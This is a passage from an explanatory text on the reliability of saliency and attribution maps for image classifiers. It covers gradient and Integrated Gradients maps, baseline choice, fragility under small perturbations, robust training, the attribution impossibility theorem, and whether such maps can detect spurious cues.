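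Suppose a network scores "sports car" as 3L + R and "convertible" as L + R, where L and R are the values of the left and right pixels. The gradient of the "sports car" score is 3 for the left pixel and 1 for the right. If we add 10R to both scores, the gradients become 3 and 11, and the highlight moves to the right pixel. The difference between the scores is 2L before and after the change, so the right pixel doesn't affect the probabilities in either network.

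This problem doesn't affect a map if g cancels in the output being explained, as it does in a probability, the training loss or the difference between two class scores. Leino and colleagues explained softmax outputs, so their sports car examples are unaffected. Averaging class-score gradients over a path or a class of images doesn't remove the problem, because the average gradient of g is still added to the result. The measured influence of hidden units also changes if the network computes g from those units.

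*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this effect in a VGG19 altered in this way. Grad-CAM maps of the class score were strongly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner, while maps of the softmax output did not change. This counts against the earlier advice to use class scores for Grad-CAM. Using the difference between two class scores avoids both this distortion and the gradients that vanish when the classifier is confident, but it explains the class only in comparison with one other class.

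The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine g even in an ordinary network, where no one has deliberately added such a function. Part of any class-score map may therefore have nothing to do with telling the classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret call class-score gradients "meaningless on their own" and advise against using them. They say deletion tests have the same weakness if they record the class score, and recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

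The loss's gradient can also change while the loss stays almost the same. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a tiny, rapid wave to the loss. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) for a pixel x changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10. Averaging the gradient along a path removes most of this effect. If the pixel goes from 0 to 1, the wave contributes at most 0.001 to the exact average. A program that samples only 50 images could miss most of the wave's roughly 1,600 cycles and get a larger error.

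### Shifting every input by a constant

Some networks represent black as 0 and white as 1, while others might use −1 and 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two such networks on handwritten digits. They trained the first on values from 0 to 1. To get the second, they shifted the inputs by m = −1 and corrected the first layer's biases, the constants that it adds to its weighted sums. With a corrected bias of b − w·m, each unit in that layer computes

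w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The unit has the same value as before the shift. All later units and the class scores are also the same, and both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. The gradients for the pixels do not change either, because the weights are the same.

We can use the earlier score, 2 + 3L + R, to see which maps change. If we subtract 1 from each pixel, the formula must become 6 + 3L + R to give the same scores. For example, an image with L = 0.1 and R = 0.9 becomes L = −0.9 and R = −0.1, and it scores 3.2 both before and after the change.

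| Map | Left and right pixel, values from 0 to 1 | Left and right pixel, values from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 0.3 and 0.9 | −2.7 and −0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.3 and 0.9 | −2.7 and −0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.9 |

A baseline of zeros is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second, so Integrated Gradients compares the input image with a different baseline image in each network. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value is black for both networks. It shifts by the same amount as the input image, so the path between them and the difference between them don't change.

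Internal Influence can also change, even though it leaves out the multiplication. For a white image and the capped score min(x₁ + x₂, 1), each pixel's influence on a path from black is 0.5. If the user switches to the second encoding and keeps Captum's default baseline of zeros, the path starts and ends at white, and the influence is 0. TruLens's direct maps change in the same way as the second row of the table, because TruLens multiplies by default. The change of encoding doesn't affect scores for hidden units at a single image, with or without the multiplication, because the units have the same values in both networks.

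Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the network's biases to compensate. The pattern then appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with both the zero and the black baseline. A uniformly black baseline does not contain the checkerboard, so the pattern remains when the baseline is subtracted from the image. Adding the pattern to the baseline as well would remove it from the map. The checkerboard is artificial, but some networks apply a patterned shift in practice by subtracting an average image pixel by pixel.

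Kindermans and colleagues treat these changes as a failure of the methods. But in the uniform case, each map is correct for its own baseline, since one compares the image with black and the other with white. The danger is that a user who leaves the baseline at zero may not know which comparison the map shows.

### A barely visible change to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the photographs but not the network. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier, labelled correctly, and limited changes to each colour value to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They found changes that moved the highlights without changing the label or much affecting the network's confidence. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlights moved to a cloud above the truck. They could move the highlights produced by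 plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, though those from Integrated Gradients were the hardest to move.

Even after random changes of the same size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. This is a strict measure, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape, so ordinary camera noise is more likely to rearrange the bright dots than to move the highlight from the truck to the cloud.

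The highlights can change because a small change in the pixels can change the gradient a lot. For example, suppose the score is max(L, R), where L and R are the brightness of the left and right pixels. At L = 0.51 and R = 0.50, the gradient is 1 for the left pixel and 0 for the right. If we swap the two values, the score is still 0.51, but the gradients are now 0 and 1. Each pixel changed by only 0.01, but the whole highlight moved from the left pixel to the right. The path version of Internal Influence jumps too, because the pixel that is brighter in the image is also brighter along the straight line from black to the image. Averaging over noisy copies of the image would soften the jump, since each pixel would be the brighter one in roughly half of the copies.

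For a smooth score and a small change δ to the image, the change in the gradient is approximately

gradient at (x + δ) − gradient at x ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how strongly the score's surface curves. For a linear model, H is zero. The surface of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the creases, as in the example.

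Ghorbani and colleagues argue that large images make the problem worse because many tiny changes can add up. In their simplest model, the score is a smooth function of one weighted sum, w·x. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the weighted sum can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, the absolute weights add up to 388 for the 150,528 values of a VGG16 input, but only 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-10 maps were indeed harder to change in the experiments.

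Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use the same kind of model to derive a limit on how far the gradient can move:

size of the change in the gradient ≤ (greatest curvature) × (length of w)² × (size of the change in the image)

Both arguments leave out that a network can move a highlight from a truck to a cloud only if it has several units with different weights whose contributions change separately. With a single weighted sum, the gradient is always a multiple of w, so all the pixel scores grow or shrink by the same factor and the map looks the same after scaling.

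The changes that most affect the map also differ from those that most affect the answer. Ghorbani and colleagues compared these two directions of change for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be at right angles. Testing only whether the label is stable would therefore not reveal an unstable map.

### Is the map or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change in highlights to the network, arguing that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the image changes. The score max(L, R) supports their argument, because the network responds only to the brighter pixel. A map that highlighted both pixels equally at L = 0.51 and R = 0.50 would be steadier, but it would misrepresent this response.

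Sarpong and Commey list stability among the properties that researchers have proposed for attribution methods. One version requires a constant K such that

difference between two maps ≤ K × difference between the two images

Plain gradients do not satisfy this in practice, and for max(L, R) no constant is large enough, because two images on either side of the crease can be as close together as we like. An explanation of a network with creases therefore cannot be both exactly sensitive and stable. The gradient describes what happens at this exact image, but a description that also holds for nearly identical photographs requires an average.

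According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, it is uncertain whether the speckle in gradient maps reflects real features of the network or a limitation of the method. If the program computes the gradients correctly, the speckle does show how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in each pixel. It is much less clear whether the speckle has anything to do with why the network recognised the object.

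Adding the same function to all the class scores leaves the network's probabilities unchanged for every possible image. The highlights can still change because the user chose to explain a single class score, which does not determine the answer by itself. When the input is shifted, the highlights change because the baseline did not shift with the image.

### The TruLens view of suitable features

In *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2022) also look for the fault in the network. They call a network conceptually sound to the extent that it uses features appropriate to its task, and they say this requires resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes. In their slides for the 2021 demonstration, they ask how to explain a network that labels an image of a dog "sports car" after such a change. If the change is too small to see, it can't have removed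 the dog's ears or added wheels, so the network must have responded to features people wouldn't consider suitable.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A network that recognised dogs by the grass around them could resist every small change and still use the wrong feature. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a stable map, because the condition concerns the answer, and Ghorbani and colleagues moved the map without changing the answer. Datta and colleagues support their view by comparing explanations of networks trained with and without a robust objective. These comparisons illustrate the benefit of robust training, but the claim that the condition is necessary depends mainly on the argument about invisible changes.

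### Why robust training gives clearer maps

Adversarial training, the most common form of robust training, searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed image. The resulting networks usually have less speckled gradient maps. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) explains this using the decision boundary, the set of images at which two classes tie.

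In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the shortest route to a different answer. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat segments. The gradient at a photograph may be perpendicular to a segment that ends far from the photograph, in which case it points toward the segment's extension, which isn't part of the boundary.

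Smoothness limits this error. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the gradient there, which is perpendicular to the boundary. If the gradient around x changes by at most λ per unit of distance, at least as far as x′, then

size of (n − gradient at x) ≤ λ × distance from x to x′

Robust training tends to make λ smaller. For ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the gradient at the photograph and the gradient at the nearest boundary point found was 8.48 in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 in a robust one. Some of this drop may occur because robust training also shrinks gradients, and shorter gradients are closer together even when the angle between them is the same.

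Wang and colleagues also propose a version of Integrated Gradients that uses the nearest boundary point as its baseline. They tested it on 1,500 photographs by measuring the share of the attribution that fell inside a box around the object.

| Method | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
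| Integrated Gradients from the boundary | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Robust training helped all four methods on this measure. But the plain gradient got 0.33 for both networks on another measure, the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores. The improvement therefore seems to come from how strongly the pixels score rather than which pixels have positive scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others include too much background. They suggest that the boundary idea may also work for the influence measure of Leino and colleagues, by averaging gradients from the boundary to the photograph instead of starting from black.

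Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a different explanation, which starts from the training objective. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the score of a linear model can change by up to

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Training against such changes therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. Suppose the right pixel's brightness, R, is always half the left pixel's brightness, L, in the training data. The scores L and 0.8L + 0.4R then agree on every training image. The second score has the smaller penalty if weights are squared, since 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8 is less than 1. With absolute weights, the penalty is 1 for the first score and 1.2 for the second, so training favours the first and the right pixel disappears from the map.

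Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the number of units grow and the allowed change shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier that is as accurate as possible and has the smallest sum of average gradient size and complexity. The theorem does not cover deep networks, and its training objective is closely related to adversarial training but equivalent to it only for certain losses. In their experiments, gradients were smaller and sparser after robust training.

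### A clear map is not necessarily faithful

In the example with L and R, the sparse map is faithful to the network that has learned the score L. But the map is sparse because the training penalised large gradients, not because the right-hand pixel contains no information about the class. The robust copy is also a different network from the original, so someone who trains it to get a clearer map learns what the copy uses, which may not be what the original uses.

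Bhusal and colleagues found that a clearer map can be less stable. The table shows their results for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Concentration is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the score. Instability compares changes in the map with changes in the class scores, and lower is better.

| | Ordinary training | Robust training | Robust training with smoothing |
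|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, concentration | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, concentration | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues found that robust training made the maps change less when noise was added to the images, but change more relative to the class scores. This increase may be partly an effect of the measure, a ratio that rises if the class scores become steadier and the map doesn't. Blurring the feature maps inside the network during training partly reversed the increase. On ImageNette, however, robust training lowered accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and made the map barely more concentrated, a tradeoff few users would accept.

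Participants in a 65-person study found the maps from the smoothed robust networks more sufficient and trustworthy, but they were judging pictures and could not check what the network had used. Bhusal and colleagues also report no loss of faithfulness on the ROAD deletion test, but smoother maps tend to score better on that test.

Srinivas and Fleuret give the strongest reason to doubt that a clear map explains the classifier's decision. They asked why class-score gradients look orderly, given that training does not determine them. They hypothesize that exp(S_c) measures how typical an image is of class c. If so, the gradient of S_c shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class. A map could then trace a dog neatly because the network has learned what dogs look like, whether or not it uses all of that to tell dogs from cats.

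To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra objective that made this implicit picture of the data either better or worse. They then generated images from each network by raising a class score step by step, and had a separate classifier label them. The labels matched the intended class for 59% of the images from an ordinary network, 73% from the improved one and 16% from the worsened one. The improved network's gradient maps became clearer and the worsened network's became noisier. Both altered networks were less accurate than the ordinary one, with the improved network at 72% and the worsened one at 75%, compared with 78%.

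In a further experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret removed the pixels that a map ranked lowest and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the images. It classified them more accurately when the maps came from the improved network than when they came from the ordinary network itself. A map can therefore do well on this test without coming from the network being tested, presumably because it shows which pixels matter in the data. The clear maps may still have been right about the ordinary network, but neither their clarity nor their test result shows that they were.

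Stability has the same limitation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tests maps against both random and worst-case changes, because no finite random sample can cover every direction in which an image might change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* labels each pixel "important" or "not important", then uses noisy copies of the image to certify which labels stay the same for every change up to a given size. The certificate covers this smoothed, two-valued map, not the original scores. A method that marked the top left corner as important in every photograph would pass perfectly, because its map would never change.

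## What may a reader conclude from a highlight map?

Even a stable, correctly computed map supports only the conclusion that, for a particular image, output and baseline, the score responds to the highlighted pixels. Changing any of these three can give a different map for the same network.

The exact wording depends on whether the map shows sensitivity or credit, and on the images over which the method averages.

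| Map | Sound reading of a bright pixel |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A slight change to this pixel would change the score for this image |
| SmoothGrad | The same, on average over noisy copies of the image |
| Path version of Internal Influence | The same, on average over the images between the baseline and this one |
| Influence for a class | The same, on average over these photographs |
| Integrated Gradients | The method credits this pixel with part of the difference in score between the baseline and this image |

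A reader of a path map can't conclude that a small change to the photograph would affect the classifier's output. In the earlier capped example, each pixel of the white image has an influence of 0.5 along the path from black, but slightly darkening either one doesn't change the output.

### Readings that go too far

A highlight map does not always outline the object, though people often read it that way, because a gradient can be largest beside the object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of map for networks that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network and divides its output among the pixels by fixed rules, highlighted the ball.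 Gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that the gradient peaks where the ball would have to be to change the network's output most, so the gradient maps correctly show sensitivity but are a poor guide to where the ball is.

The same experiment suggests that dark pixels can matter too. During training, the networks learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it. The LRP maps began to highlight the tunnel, but the gradient maps never did. We can't assume the LRP maps are correct, but the networks did dig tunnels, so the tunnel probably affected their moves. Earlier sections gave other reasons why a pixel that matters can stay dark, such as saturation, an unsuitable baseline or the way the program draws the scores.

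A highlight on the object does not show that the classifier is right. VGG16 wrongly labelled the octopus in *Saliency Maps* an "eel" with a probability of 70%, yet the SmoothGrad map mostly highlights the animal. Conversely, the Grad-CAM map for the correctly labelled greyhound highlights only the area around the book beside the dog.

A highlight on the background is not proof of a fault. Suppose a network has to judge how pale a car's paint is, and the lighting varies from photograph to photograph. A pixel on the car has the brightness paint + light, and a pixel on the wall behind it has the brightness light. The network can remove the effect of the lighting by subtracting one from the other:

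score = car pixel − wall pixel = (paint + light) − light = paint

The gradients are 1 for the car and −1 for the wall, so a map of absolute values highlights both equally. *Explainable AI needs formalization* uses the term "suppressor variables" for inputs that, like the wall, are uninformative by themselves. It lists gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP among the methods that assign importance to them. The map correctly shows that the score responds to the wall, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that pale walls tend to appear with pale cars in the training data, or that responding to the wall is a flaw in the network.

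A map shows where the score is sensitive, but not which property of the region matters. A network could respond to a wheel's colour, texture or round shape, and the same pixels could be highlighted each time. *Easy Interpretation of Image Classification Results with Feature-level Visualization* (Bhati, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds up pixel scores over named parts of an animal, so a user can compare how much the eyes and ears contributed to the label "Persian cat". This makes it easier to compare photographs, but the totals still only identify locations. If the ears contributed most, the totals don't show whether the network responded to their shape or the colour of their fur.

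Some properties that affect a model's output, such as an object's orientation, have no location in the image, so a highlight map cannot show them. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. They measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated each view with the animal's correct name. The association was strongest when the animal stood sideways and weakest when it faced towards or away from the camera.

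### The impossibility theorem

If a method is both complete and linear, a reader cannot in general conclude from a positive score that brightening the pixel would raise the output, or from a score of zero that changing the pixel would have no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Attributions are complete if they add up to the change in output. When the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, a linear method gives each pixel the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole score. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

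Together, the two properties have a strong consequence. If the score is a sum of one-pixel functions, the attribution of pixel j must be

attribution of pixel j = f_j(value in the image) − f_j(value in the baseline)

Only the function's values at the two end points matter, so the function can take any values in between. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and we want to know how the score changes when the pixel changes by up to 0.1. The table shows three possible score functions, each linear between the listed values.

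| Pixel value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that rises near the image | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Score that falls near the image | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Score that never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores are 0 at both the baseline and the image, so every complete and linear method gives the pixel an attribution of 0 in each case. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The general proof works the same way, starting with any chosen behaviour near the image and then changing the function farther away until the attribution has the desired value.

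Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a user who must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user switches to the second when that is true. Both refer to the network on which the user does worst. The theorem is

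specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already reaches the limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always answering "rises" also reaches it, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

The theorem requires that the pixel have room to change in both directions and that the baseline have some weight outside the range of changes in question. A completely black or white pixel can change in only one direction, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The theorem also requires that the networks include functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

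Specificity and sensitivity refer to the worst case, so the theorem rules out a guarantee, but attributions could still succeed with a particular network. A trained classifier may behave nothing like the three scores in the table, but the user would need something other than the attributions to know that.

The bare average of gradients is not complete, so the theorem does not cover Internal Influence directly. For pixels, however, the path version is simply Integrated Gradients divided by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is 0.6 here and the same for all three scores. The division can't separate scores that Integrated Gradients leaves equal. For the rising score, the slope is −0.2 over the first five sixths of the path and 1 over the last sixth:

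influence = 5/6 × (−0.2) + 1/6 × 1 = 0

The other two scores also have an influence of 0, so the path version has the same weakness, even though the theorem as worded does not cover it.

The plain gradient does separate the three scores, with values of 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a pixel. How small they must be depends on the network, and the gradient does not show how the output changes beyond the next crease.

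Their result about average cases is less convincing. They claim that for scores of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. In the proof, they treat the average baseline value as zero, which their stated conditions do not require. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.9, which meets those conditions, the signs differ less than 1% of the time.

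The experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They picked 20 images and ten pixels at random, changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the output. They checked how well the attributions predicted both the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did little better than guessing. On tables of data, such as credit applications, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better.

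This is a surprisingly bad result for the plain gradient, which ought to predict the effects of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables were simpler, so their gradients stayed informative over a wider range. Results were similar for changes between 1% and 50%. For smaller changes, rounding often left the output unchanged, so a single pixel's effect may have been too small to measure reliably even at 1%. A map of a whole region could be more dependable than these single-pixel tests suggest, but Bilodeau and colleagues did not test that.

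### Finding a false cue

A main use of highlight maps is to check whether a classifier relies on a false cue, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but has nothing to do with it. In the best-known success, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that is not a neural network, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses almost as well as a neural network, with an average precision of 80.45% compared with 81.60%.

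The LRP maps highlighted horses and riders for the neural network, but the lower left corner of the image for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source. The tag appeared mainly on horse pictures, and apparently no one had noticed it when the collection became a standard benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the maps by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps because they show that adding or removing the tag can change the classifier's answer.

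The horse pictures also show why one map isn't enough to tell how a classifier recognises a whole class. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped maps with similar highlights and found four patterns for "horse": a horse and rider, a tag in an upright photograph, a tag in a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Someone who had seen only a map from the first group would have concluded that the classifier recognised horses properly. *ExSum* (2022) argues that people do draw such general conclusions from explanations of single examples. When they say that a model relies on a watermark, they mean in any image with the watermark, not just the ones they looked at.

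Sorting the maps also exposed a false cue that the neural network relied on. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of photographs that were not square. For aeroplanes, these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. People had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and it became visible only when a program compared many maps. When the researchers changed how they filled in the borders, the network's output changed substantially.

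Lapuschkin and colleagues found their cues after the fact and did not know how many others they had missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues themselves. They used X-rays of hands (for estimating the patient's age group), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds. In each set, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it made the network assign more than 85% of images from other classes to that class, and as normal if no cue did so for more than 10%.

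The first test was whether a map picks out a cue that the user already suspects. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Images | Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
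| Knees | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can detect a visible cue, based on the rows for networks that rely on the tag. But the values for normal networks are nearly the same, and for dogs the plain gradient resembles the tag more closely in the normal network than in the one that relies on the tag. A user who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't tell whether the network relies on it.

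There are two reasons to be cautious about the similar values. Maps that are dark almost everywhere score as similar on this measure, whatever they highlight. A normal network can also respond weakly to the tag without changing its answer. A map scaled to full brightness would then correctly highlight the tag but hide how weak the response was. In either case, the highlight alone is not evidence that the tag decides the answer. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even when the user knew what to look for.

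A user who doesn't know the cue may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network's maps for such images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for the three methods in the table and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown cue. The maps with lower similarity did differ, but a user normally has only one network and so can't make the comparison. Even if the user had both, a difference between two maps of a hand without a tag would not suggest that the problem is a tag.

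The discovery of the horse tag is consistent with this. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know about the tag either, but the map could highlight it because their test photographs contained it. Unknown cues are much harder to find when the test images lack them, which may happen if a hospital tests a network on X-rays from a different machine. Looking through maps is therefore most useful when the images come from the same source as the training data.

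Two other papers reach more optimistic conclusions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on this task. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* looks for the cue in the training images instead. It scores how strongly a training image affects the answer for a test image, then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the training image's pixels. The resulting map can highlight a patch in the training image, and the paper reports that it reveals shortcuts of this kind that ordinary maps miss. Looking there seems sensible, since any cue the network has learned must be in the training data.

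### What people do with the maps

Readers can ignore a warning in a map. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw another type of explanation, and a control group saw only the classifier's answers. The researchers told half of the participants that the classifier might rely on false cues.

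| Median recommendation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | False cue, not warned | False cue, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a network's output depends on concepts that the user names, such as stripes. Only the participants who used TCAV and had been warned rejected the faulty network. The maps helped somewhat, lowering the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant had doubts and still did not reject the network.

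*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a similar result. The researchers trained a network to rely on the backgrounds of animal photographs. The maps did emphasise the backgrounds, but participants were still unsure whether the network was reliable and did not reject it outright. The maps were also little help with mislabelled training images, because maps from a network trained with the wrong label looked much like those from one trained with the right label.

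Both experiments measured whether people reject a bad classifier, which is harder than noticing that something is odd. A person who sees a bright background has to decide whether it is a false cue, useful context or noise, and the map doesn't help with that. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which highlight maps were no more effective on image tasks than showing people the most similar training images. Those images could help people judge an answer better because they show what the network was trained on, though they don't show which part of the photograph it used.

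The maps did badly in the experiments with false cues, where participants had to make a decision with a correct answer. The ophthalmologists and the participants in the robust-training study only rated the maps.

### Editing the image

The direct way to find out what happens when the image changes is to change it and run the classifier again, but a guarantee can require many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels under a watermark and a network whose output can't change faster than its input. Their method needs about 20,000 runs to test whether changing these pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, if it is to detect such an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. A user with a specific hypothesis can test it with far fewer runs, but might miss an effect that appears only for an unusual combination of pixel values.

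Penzel and Denzler edit properties of an image, such as fur colour, instead of pixels. They trained three networks to tell cats from dogs, one on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. They then used an image-editing model to darken the fur of a light dog step by step. The network trained on dark cats and light dogs changed its prediction from "dog" to "cat", although the animal stayed the same. The network trained on ordinary photographs continued to classify it as a dog. When Penzel and Denzler darkened the background instead, none of the three networks changed its prediction.

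Maps from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image, responded to fur colour in the two biased networks. But these maps were hard to distinguish from the ordinary network's map, because fur covers the animal and that area was useful to all three networks. The edits separated the effect of colour from that of other features in the same area.

In a similar medical example, some photographs of harmless moles contain colourful patches, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign of healthy skin. Penzel and Denzler trained classifiers on data in which half of the mole photographs had such patches, then gradually blended patches into photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. On average, a ResNet-18 network trained on these data switched from "melanoma" to "harmless mole" as the patch became visible, while a version trained without patches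 did not. The edit directly measures the false cue's harmful effect on the prediction, which could leave a patient's melanoma undiagnosed.

They also compared how well their score and highlight maps indicate whether an edit will change the answer. For the network that had learned from dark cats, their score was right 84% of the time and Integrated Gradients 65%. On the skin photographs, across four types of network, their score was right 93% to 96% of the time and the maps 73% to 80%. The comparison favors their score, which uses the network's outputs for the edited images, and those same outputs determine whether the answer changes. The changed answers themselves are therefore more convincing evidence.

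Editing has its own weaknesses. An editing model may alter more than the user asked for, so someone has to check the results. The user must also choose which property to test, because the method doesn't suggest any. For this reason, Penzel and Denzler see their method as a complement to highlight maps, which can suggest where to start.

### A worked reading

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a red car with a hard roof "sports car", and a user wants to know why the label was not "convertible". The user uses the difference between the two class scores as the output, computes the path version of Internal Influence from a black baseline, and sees a bright area on the roof. The user can conclude that, for this photograph, the difference between the two scores responds to the roof pixels, on average along the path from black.

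The network could still be responding to the hard roof itself, its red colour, its outline against the sky, or the fact that it hides the seats. The user picks the first as a hypothesis and makes one edit for each alternative, plus a control edit to a part of the car that the map left dark. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Edit | "Sports car" score minus "convertible" score |
|---|---|
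| None | 3.0 |
| Blur a part of the door as large as the roof | 2.8 |
| Paint the roof grey | 2.7 |
| Replace the sky behind the roof with trees | 2.9 |
| Replace the roof with a folded soft top | −1.0 |
| Replace the roof with a folded soft top and cover the seats | −0.6 |

Blurring the door lowers the difference by 0.2, a rough measure of how much any edit disturbs the network. Changing the colour or the background has about as large an effect, so neither explains the decision well. Removing the roof lowers the difference by 4.0 and puts "convertible" ahead. With the seats covered, the drop is still 3.6, so the visible seats account for only a small part of the roof's effect.

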